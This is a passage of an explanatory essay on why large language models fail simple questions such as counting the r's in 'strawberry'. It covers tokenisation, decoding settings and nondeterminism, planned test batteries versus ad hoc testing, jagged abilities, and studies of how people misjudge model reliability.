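# How simple failures in large language models are found, and why ad hoc testing misses them

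## What counts as a simple failure, and how language models are tested

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge body of text that answers questions by producing more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The best of them now contribute to research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But models of the same generation still get easy questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs at the front had no steam rising from them. Models from more than one company failed to give the correct answer, which is four.

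A simple failure is a wrong answer to a question that most people could answer with a little care and no special knowledge. Unless people have tried a question, calling it easy is only the tester's opinion. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 draft questions to four people, who had pen and paper but no calculator, web search or AI, and who usually needed a minute or two. About 80% of their answers were right. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with any that turned out to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. On the remaining 136, people were right 90.8% of the time, so a model that misses one in a hundred of these questions is doing better than a person.

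### How a model arrives at an answer

Before a model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words or numbers. The model works on these tokens rather than on individual letters, which is one reason to expect trouble with a question like how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026), a survey of the field, lists splitting text into tokens among the likely causes of counting errors.

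The answer comes out one token at a time. The model computes a score s(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(s(v)/T) ÷ (the sum of exp(s(w)/T) over all tokens w)

T is the temperature, a setting that testers can sometimes choose. The program picks a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the computation for the next one.

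Greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0, always picks the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the same model can often run either way, so randomness comes from how people run a model, not from the model itself.

The decoding method can determine whether an answer is right. Suppose a model has to count a list of 12 words, and "11" has a probability of 60% and "12" a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding gives 11 every time. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the right answer in 40% of runs (a run is one attempt at one question), and sampling at temperature 0.5, which widens the gap between the two probabilities, gives it in about 31%. If the probabilities are swapped, greedy decoding is always right, which hides a weakness that sampling at temperature 1 would expose in 40% of runs. Such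 distortions are part of why the researcher Miller, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), cautions against testing at temperature 0.

Greedy decoding often gives different answers on different runs, though in theory it should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can change a sum. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process many users' questions in one batch, the size of the batch depends on how busy the servers are, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. *GYROval* reports that when the lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0, it produced 80 different texts. With software that made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all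 1,000 outputs were identical. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, the variation left at temperature 0 occurs only in the few cases where two options are nearly tied.

In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, then uses that text to compute the answer. This can greatly improve accuracy. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast Google model from July 2026, got 55.0% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try with no reasoning and 83.8% with reasoning set high. But reasoning does not always help. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 77 models count strings of identical items with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. Dai and Fan argue that a note such as "40 so far" is of little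 use when nothing marks which of the identical items was the fortieth. Reasoning can also amplify the effect of small rounding differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of steps.

Many chat products let a model run code or search the web. If a calculator works out 4,817 × 9,236, the correct result is no evidence that the model can multiply. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore separate the model from the system around it, meaning the interface and the tools. Someone who just wants a sum done cares about the system, but testing what the model can do requires switching the tools off, as Kelly and colleagues did.

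### What a wrong answer can mean

If a model counts 11 words in a list of 12, it may lack the skill. It may also have the skill but apply it inconsistently, so that it counts animals correctly but not towns, or gets the same list right an hour later. Or it may have misread the question and counted only the distinct words when it should have counted them all. One wrong answer is not enough to tell which, because all three problems can produce the answer 11.

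Repeating a question shows whether an error is intermittent or systematic, meaning that it returns whenever the model receives a particular input. A model can fail systematically on one question and still have the skill that the question was meant to test. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of every question and ran each version six times. Averaged over 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the study's strictest score came from versions that a model got wrong in all six runs. But when one of the twelve best models made an error in a group of four versions, it usually erred on only one and answered the other three correctly every time.

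The text of some wrong answers shows that the model misread the question. In about 8% of the wrong runs, the model missed the detail that mattered and either solved the well-known form of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. An AI model sorted the runs, so that figure is approximate.

Song and colleagues similarly distinguish outright failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic split the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and an inconsistent part, and found that the inconsistent part increasingly dominates as tasks get harder and the reasoning gets longer. This finding may not apply to easy questions, where the tasks are short, but it suggests that a single run is a poor guide to either kind of error.

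### Ad hoc testing and test batteries

Most people test a model by typing in a few questions and looking at the answers. Ad hoc testing means trying whatever questions come to mind, without planning what they cover or counting the tries. A test battery is a planned set of questions that covers chosen skills and varies chosen features, with checkable answers. Both may contain the same question, but they differ in what the tester writes down, as an invented example about counting words in a list shows.

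| What the tester records | Five improvised questions | A planned grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | Nothing | Lists of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 words; animals, towns, invented words, or one word repeated |
| How they were chosen | Whatever came to mind, mostly short lists of fruit | Ten random lists for each of the 24 combinations |
| Number of tries | About five | Three runs of each of 240 questions, 720 in all |
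| Settings | Whatever the chat app used that day | Named model and date, temperature 1, reasoning off, no tools |
| Scoring rule | It looked right | The exact number, or wrong |

Suppose the model counts every list of up to 15 words correctly and gets half of the longer ones wrong. It gets all the improvised lists of six or eight fruits right, and would get fifty more like them right too. On the grid, it gives about 180 wrong answers, all on lists of 20 words or more, so the tester also learns where to look next.

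Testers can also miss a failure by chance. If the model instead gets one list in ten wrong at random, whatever its length, it has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of answering all five questions correctly. Asking more questions reduces that chance, but doesn't help if the questions are too narrow. A screenshot of a wrong answer can mislead in the opposite direction, since nobody else can tell whether it took one try or fifty to get it.

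Dai and Fan's study shows how planned testing finds failures that ad hoc testing misses. They asked 205 models to count the items in strings of every length, in ascending order, and accepted only the exact number. They then estimated the length at which each model stops being right more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. One of the stronger models, claude-fable-5, was right at nearly every length up to 317 and then failed within a narrow band, which a test with a dozen letters would not have revealed. Stopping at the first wrong answer would not have located the limit either, because in 284 of 296 measurements the first error was an isolated slip. The layout of the string also mattered. One leading model counted to 89 when the items were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

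A battery of questions also has blind spots, which a reader can find in the record of how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues kept a draft question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs, and they also wanted the failure to look absurd. This is a sensible way to collect weak points, but the resulting failure rate can't be used to estimate how often a model goes wrong in everyday use.

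### Average scores and jagged abilities

Accuracy is the share of the questions in a set that a model answers correctly, and the failure rate is the share it gets wrong. A benchmark is a standard test that many groups run so that they can compare models. When the leading models all score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad academic exam on which models had passed 90%. The usual response is to write a harder exam. That paper introduced one, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. Nearly 1,000 researchers contributed questions, according to Texas A&M University (2026). Exams like this test the upper limit of what models can do, so they leave out simple questions.

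A high average can hide a pattern of failure even when the test includes easy questions. A model with 95% accuracy on 1,000 questions has made 50 errors. Those errors may be scattered across the test, or the model may have failed all 50 questions that involved a long list.

Researchers call this kind of uneven ability "jagged". The word caught on after Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is credited with the term "jagged intelligence". Morris and colleagues point out that jaggedness only makes sense relative to people, whose abilities are also uneven. A model with exactly our pattern of strengths and weaknesses would seem smooth to us.

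Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, which measures how unevenly a model performs across tasks relative to people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, capping the result (for instance, at 3 in either direction). The index is the standard deviation of these distances across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to rank models, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The index should also be reported with the average distance, because a model that was equally bad at everything would have an index of 0.

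Weak spots in a model are a problem for users mainly because they are hard to locate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the typical experience, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Theory has given little help so far in predicting where the next weak spot will be. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) explains part of the pattern, but only for networks trained on an artificial task for which the researchers knew every intermediate quantity in advance. Researchers rarely know these quantities for a large model.

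Song and colleagues observe that work on reasoning failures typically begins with simple, intuitive tests that reveal a glaring failure, followed by larger systematic evaluations to find out how general it is. On this account, ad hoc testing is useful because a battery varies only the features its designers thought of, and a stray question can expose one they missed. *Humanity's First Exam* started this way, from blunders that people had posted on X and Reddit after new models came out. Its makers sorted those errors into kinds and wrote new questions for each kind before counting failures.

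## Counting the letters in "strawberry": a failure found by anecdote

Ordinary users found the best-known simple failure of language models. In August 2024, a post went viral on the social network Mastodon about a user who had asked ChatGPT how many r's are in "strawberry". ChatGPT answered two instead of three. When the user told it to count the two halves separately, it counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and still answered two for the whole word. The blogger legoktm reproduced the first answer on August 10 in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024).

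The question spread quickly. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected posts from later that month, including one by the novelist John Scalzi about a different model. That model accepted the correction to three, then gave the wrong number when Scalzi asked again in the same conversation. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that happened to be code-named Strawberry. Early users soon caught it miscounting letters too, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI's New "Strawberry" AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes*.

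A year later, on August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and advertised it as having PhD-level expertise. The same day, the sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many times b appears in "blueberry". The correct answer is two, but *Blueberry Hill* (Healy, 2025) shows GPT-5 answering three, and still answering three after several rounds of objections. Sherwood News (2025) reported that a user asked GPT-5 that week for the US states with an R in their names, and the list included Indiana and Illinois.

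On September 13, 2026, a content creator called Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT spelled the word out correctly and still gave three.

### What the model receives instead of letters

The usual explanation is that models work on tokens. When someone types "How many R's are in strawberry?" to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, software first turns the sentence into eight numbers. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* lists them. 5299 stands for "How", 1991 for "many", and 101830 for "strawberry" with the space in front of it. Nothing about the number 101830 indicates that the word contains an r, let alone three.

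Small differences in typing change the tokens. Without a space in front of the word, GPT-4o's software splits it into "st", "raw" and "berry". In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) wrote "strawberry" in sixteen ways, with capitals, brackets and other marks, and found that the older GPT-4 used 22 different tokens across them. A model has to learn that all these sequences stand for the same word with the same spelling.

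A model can learn which letters a token contains, but only indirectly. *CUTE* (2024), a set of spelling tests by Edman, Schmid and Fraser, points out that a model has to infer the letters from the contexts where the token appears in training. Some text does include spellings, for instance when a writer spells out a name, but people seldom write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) compare spelling to common-sense facts, which are also too obvious for most people to write down.

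To see how such knowledge develops, Cosma and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 19 artificial tasks, such as deleting every r from a sentence or writing it backwards. None of the tasks involved counting. The models did poorly on the letter tasks for a long stretch of training, then improved suddenly. The improvement came later when the vocabulary had more tokens. With a small added component that gave them direct access to the letters in each token, the models learned the skill early, whatever the vocabulary size. So tokens do make spelling hard to learn, at least for small models in an artificial setting.

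Writing the word out helps because it splits one difficult step into several easy ones. A model that answers straight away has to recover the spelling and count the r's while producing a single token. Writing s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y first puts each letter into the text separately, where later steps can use it. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, counted the b's in "blueberry" by writing a numbered list of the nine letters and marking the b's. Numbering the letters also avoids the trouble with counting identical items that Dai and Fan described.

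Either the spelling or the count can still be wrong. In one of its wrong answers, GPT-5 Chat misspelled "blueberry" as "blueberrby", which does have three b's. The "seventeen" video shows a correct spelling followed by a wrong count.

### Testing the token account

If the errors came from how software splits words into pieces, some splits should lead to more errors than others. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 randomly chosen words. They marked a word wrong if any of its counts was wrong. GPT-4o did best but still got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the models failed on more than half.

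The errors did not follow the pattern the token account would suggest. The models seldom listed letters that were absent from a word, so they evidently had some information about spelling. The errors were mainly on letters that occur more than once, and the count was usually too low. When a letter occurred exactly twice, the error rate was about the same whether both copies were in one token or in two. Error rates were no lower for common words than for rare ones.

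*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) was a larger test of seven models, all at temperature 0, with 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. One task was the "strawberry" question with other words and letters. The models averaged 77.3% on it, ranging from 61.9% for Llama-3.3-70B to 89.5% for GPT-4o.

Both studies measured how strongly errors correlated with various features of the word. The table covers only GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The two columns use different kinds of correlation and different scoring rules, so values are best compared within each column.

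| Feature of the word | Fu and colleagues | Uzan and Pinter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of letters | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Average letters per token | not measured | 0.08 |
| Repetition | 0.50 | 0.34 |

In the first column, repetition means the number of surplus copies of letters, and in the second, the number of times the queried letter occurs. It predicts errors best in both. The number of tokens predicts little, and its 0.19 may partly reflect that longer words have more tokens. Average token length hardly matters either. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that more tokens per item did not make the items in a list harder to count.

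Token length does matter when models have to locate a letter. Uzan and Pinter also asked for the position of a letter, such as the last n in "cinnamon". The models averaged only 43.6% on first occurrences and 32.4% on last ones. GPT-4o's errors on this task depended more on the length of the token containing the letter than on any other feature. Long tokens seem to interfere more with locating letters than with counting them.

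These correlations don't rule out tokens as a cause. In both studies, the models received every word as tokens, so comparing one word with another can't show how well they would do if they received letters instead. Xu and Ma tested this in *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) by splitting the word whose letters were to be counted into single-character tokens. The models did no better, and sometimes did worse. But they had been trained on ordinary tokens, so they may have had little practice in reading words one letter at a time.

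Rabe and colleagues avoided that objection by changing the training. They trained two versions of a model with roughly 800 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on the same text in the same order. One version also received information about each token's spelling. It got 27.4% of 2,450 letter-counting questions right, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary version. *StochasTok* also reports that models learn spelling better when the same text is split into tokens in varying ways during training. Access to spelling therefore helps a good deal, but Rabe and colleagues' model with spelling information still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, which fits with Fu and colleagues' conclusion that counting is a separate difficulty.

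In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the letter count missing from their answers. They gave 10,000 prompts to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, and the models had to answer at once, with a single token. Most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Before being trained to follow instructions, the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Balancing the right answers exposed the bias towards 1. Most letters in a word occur only once, so a model that always answers 1 would look quite competent on letters picked at random.

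The researchers then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. At the end of the word, the probes recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers (the successive stages of the computation), including for words not used to fit them. They often recovered the right count even when the model's answer was wrong. The probes were less accurate at the end of the whole prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layers then shifted probability towards the model's default answer, such as 1.

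This is good evidence that these small models often have the information and fail to use it, but weaker evidence about why. A probe can find a count that the model doesn't use in its computation, and Datta and colleagues caution that their methods don't guarantee a complete causal picture. They also didn't test large models or models that reason before answering.

The studies suggest that the token account is only partly right. Tokens explain why a model has to learn spellings that a person can see, but they don't explain why it fails on some words and not others. The number of repeated letters in a word predicts those failures much better.

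### What a screenshot proves

A genuine screenshot of a wrong answer proves that the product gave that answer at least once, which refutes any claim that it never makes such mistakes. It doesn't establish how often they happen, and the famous cases show that a screenshot can leave out much else.

The number of tries matters because answers vary. One of Healy's students asked GPT-5 the "blueberry" question and got the right answer. A reader of Language Log tried "strawberry" on Google's Gemini, which at the time offered several drafts of each reply. Only one draft was right, and when the reader ran the question again, all of them were wrong. Depending on which draft someone saved, Gemini could have looked able or unable to count the letters.

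It may also be unclear which model and settings produced an answer. GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app used a router, software that decides whether a question goes to a reasoning model or to a faster one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been broken around the launch, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Asking the product which model it is isn't a reliable way to find out. In the "seventeen" video, ChatGPT said it was GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model could pass questions to a stronger one, but had not done so in the video.

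We also can't infer much about other words or other models from a screenshot. Another Language Log reader found that ChatGPT got "strawberry" wrong but "raspberry" and "loganberry" right. Uzan and Pinter found almost no overlap between the counting questions that different models got wrong, so one model's failure on a word is little evidence that another model will fail on it.

Some of these gaps take little work to fill. Max Woolf (2025) turned Healy's anecdote into a small experiment, asking ten models how many times r appears in "strawberry", 100 times each, and how many times b appears in "blueberry", 274 times each. Woolf used the default settings to match what an ordinary user would get. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash got "strawberry" right every time. Most models were also perfect on "blueberry", but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. Woolf got the same poor results when querying that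 model directly through OpenAI's own interface, so the broken router could not explain them.

The experiment confirmed that Healy had found a real weakness in one model. It also undercut a popular reply to Healy, that language models can't count letters because they process text as tokens, since the other models should then have failed too. But the experiment tested only two words, which is too few to give a failure rate for letter counting in general.

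The anecdotes are still useful, because they take only a few seconds to produce and anyone who doubts one can repeat it. Specialists already knew about this family of errors. In February 2024 Andrej Karpathy published a lecture on tokens that, according to Willison (2024), covered the inability of models to reverse strings. But "strawberry" made the problem famous, and Fu, Cosma, Uzan and their colleagues all cite the question as an example of the failure they set out to explain. The word was also a lucky choice, because it has three r's, and Fu and colleagues found that most models can't reliably count letters that occur more than twice. Someone who asked about the w instead would probably have got the right answer and missed the failure.

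### Do developers fix the famous questions?

Many people suspect that AI companies fix a model's answer to a question once it becomes embarrassing, without fixing the underlying weakness. Part of this is well documented, in that models have repeatedly got the famous question right but still missed very similar ones.

Woolf's results for GPT-5 Chat are the best evidence. A model that failed on 3% of runs would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 runs, so GPT-5 Chat was reliable on "strawberry", at least with that wording. Yet it often failed on "blueberry", which should be easier because the letter being counted occurs only twice. Familiarity with the "strawberry" question, rather than the difficulty of counting, would explain the difference.

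Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is more anecdotal. In November 2025 Rabe and colleagues found that the leading models answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failed on small variations of it. Misspelling the word with an extra r and adding a distracting remark in brackets was enough to make Gemini fail. The examples were easy to find, and the researchers picked them from a few attempts.

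On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar (2026) reported that it failed again when users switched to "cranberry". 9to5Google repeatedly got the answer 1, though "cranberry" also has three r's. A few days later, the blogger smileplease (2026), in *how many e are in strawberry*, asked ChatGPT how many e's are in "strawberry" and several times got the answer 3, when there is only one. ChatGPT seems to associate the number 3 with "strawberry" regardless of the letter, though this is one person's record of a few chats.

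Outside observers have only inferred how the famous answer got into the models, based on what the models answer. Woolf thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably put the question into their training data. Rabe and colleagues present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence of explicit training, and 9to5Google mentions a suspicion that OpenAI hardcoded the answer.

After August 2024, a great many web pages stated that "strawberry" has three r's, and a model trained on those pages could also pick up the answer without anyone at the company intending it. Even the prompt that Fu and colleagues used, which they published in full, has "strawberry" as its worked example and gives the number of r's as three. Telling a deliberate fix from this kind of unintended learning would require the developers' training records, not just the model's answers.

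If there was a fix, it didn't hold everywhere. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two Rs in strawberry* (2025) reported the old error in ChatGPT in December 2025, four months after Woolf had found several GPT-5 models perfect on the same word. The two tests used different models and accessed them in different ways, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to believe in a single permanent patch. Whatever the cause, a test of letter counting should either leave out "strawberry" or compare it with unfamiliar words that have the same length and the same number of repeated letters.

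### Letter counting in late 2026

The controlled scores come from models that companies have since replaced. *CharBench* tests models up to GPT-4o, and the models whose internals Datta and colleagues examined are small and date from 2024. For the strongest models of late 2026, the public evidence on letter counting is still largely anecdotal.

These models probably count the letters of ordinary words correctly most of the time, especially when they reason or spell the word out first. Most of Woolf's ten models already did so for two words in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. It is much less certain how often they fail on rare, invented or misspelled words, where a memorised answer doesn't help. Users may also get answers from a weaker model without knowing it, as in the "seventeen" video, where the person talking to ChatGPT got the answer of a model older and weaker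 than GPT-6.

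## What people expect a capable model to get right

The "strawberry" failure surprised people because ChatGPT could already write essays and code, and they assumed that anything able to do that could also spell. The same assumption affects testing, because someone who is sure a model will get an easy question right has little reason to ask it. A failure can therefore go unnoticed until somebody asks it by accident or as a joke.

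### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use one of a model's answers to judge what else it can do. Participants in their online survey read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

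Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT could tell them apart about 81% of the time. People evidently generalise in similar ways, or BERT would have had little to learn.

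Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions for 10,000 pairs of questions to estimate how often an answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. They estimated a 46% chance after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, if a model correctly answered a basic question about colour, people would probably not change their view of its ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer would be more likely to shake their confidence. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

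Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe the reasoning behind this habit mathematically. In their model, people assume that whoever is answering has a single level of ability in a subject, that each problem has a single level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Under these assumptions, success on a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. The standard statistical models for scoring school exams make the same assumptions.

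An invented example shows why easy questions can seem a waste of time. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak model solves 80% and 10%. Before testing, the tester expects the model to solve 35% of hard problems. If the model solves one easy problem, that figure rises to only 38%. If it solves a hard one instead, it is 86% likely to be strong, and the tester now expects it to solve 96% of easy problems without having asked any. This reasoning is sensible as long as the problems that are easy for people are also easy for the model.

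To test whether people rely on that condition, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, they lowered their forecast for ChatGPT by about 3 points, while participants forecasting a person's answers lowered theirs by 6.5.

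Experience didn't fully correct the mistake. In another of their experiments, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was much better on the hard problems (66% against 23%) but worse on the easy ones (66% against 78%). At the end, 34% of participants still gave both kinds to the AI when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough.

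A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, either among the simplest diagrams or among the most complex. Participants then bid money to use it. More errors led to lower bids, but the difficulty of the diagrams it got wrong hardly mattered. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. Perhaps those who follow the subject have come to expect odd mistakes.

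People can expect odd mistakes without knowing where they will occur, and even specialists are poor at predicting this. In a small pilot study in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning read descriptions of tests and predicted how accurate models would be on them. Their predictions were off by an average of 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average score every time.

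### Why a stronger model can do worse

Wrong expectations can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler, single-variable kind. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users of the second see it solve advanced problems and trust it with all their mathematics. If the three kinds of problem come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

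They then looked for this effect in eight real models. For each pair of questions, they estimated a person's confidence b, between 0 and 1, that the model would get the second question right after seeing its answer to the first. They scored that confidence against the model's actual result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

A model scores higher when it is confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. The weight α depends on how serious errors are. Someone willing to use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong would set α to 1, and someone who needs to be 99% sure would set it to 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

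With α at 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. With α at 99, the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379.

The second gap, which produces the reversal, is tiny. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model got wrong, so people would have been a little over 60% confident in both models' wrong answers. The confidence figures are also BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs, not direct measurements from people. The result suggests that people couldn't foresee GPT-4's errors any more easily than those of a far weaker model. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was the riskier of the two.

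### Whether errors fall where people find questions hard

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared models' errors with people's ideas of difficulty. It tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023, and scored about 4.2 million answers. The questions covered five areas: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rearranging a timetable.

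The researchers surveyed people about how hard such questions were and gave each one a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. For addition, the number of carries best matched how hard people expected a sum to be. The sum 24,427 + 7,120 scored 35, and the sum of a 22-digit number and a 20-digit number scored 99.

On average, how hard people find a question was a good guide to how models would do, since nearly all the models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose. But Zhou and colleagues found only one area almost free of errors, GPT-4's answers to science questions of low to medium difficulty. Elsewhere, they found no level of difficulty low enough for a model to be reliable. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

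Some of these failures would not count as simple, because even the easiest questions on the scale could be hard. People expected 18% of others to fail to unscramble "efe" into a word, and the city questions required knowledge of geography. Addition is a better example of a simple failure. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who has seen a model add numbers of 50 digits or more and then finds that it fails on "Add 3913 and 92", though it may succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

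These errors would do less damage if people could spot them. In a second survey, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, and not only on hard questions. Such mistakes were rare enough to be safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort. Newer models also made checking harder. Early ones often produced text that didn't answer the question, while GPT-4 almost always gave a plausible answer, right or wrong. In ad hoc testing, the person who asks the question usually marks the answer too, often just by looking at it, so testers will miss some failures even when they ask a question that triggers them.

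### From calculus to arithmetic

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as undisputed that a person proficient in calculus can do simple arithmetic. People learn arithmetic first and use it at almost every step of a calculus problem, so success at calculus is good evidence that a person can do arithmetic.

The same inference works for a model only if its success on hard problems depends on the easy skill and if that skill is just as reliable when needed on its own. Training doesn't guarantee either condition. The training text contains worked calculus and simple sums side by side, and a model can get better at one without first mastering the other.

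*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general condition for when an exam designed for people is also valid for a model. A few questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good exam includes a question that catches each of them. The exam is valid for a model if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. A model that misunderstands in some other way can answer every question correctly and still lack the skill.

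One study asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as a type of rhyme or a term from game theory, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they only had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong roughly 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. But applying a concept can be harder than defining it. The study treats it as true by definition that a person who can define a concept can use it, yet many students memorise definitions they can't apply.

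Yang and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using pairs in which the easy problem is literally part of the hard one. An easy problem asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows, which nobody can work out properly without first finding the number of bedrooms. If P(a) is a model's chance of solving the easy problem in a pair and P(b) its chance of solving the hard one, its consistency score is

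(the sum of P(a) × P(b) over all pairs) ÷ (the sum of P(b) over all pairs)

This is the chance that a model gets the easy problem right, given that it got the hard one right in a separate run. The results for mathematics, from early 2024, show how much a hard success tells a tester:

| Model | Easy problems right | Easy problem right, given success on the hard one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70.5% | 83.7% |
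| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.9% | 90.7% |
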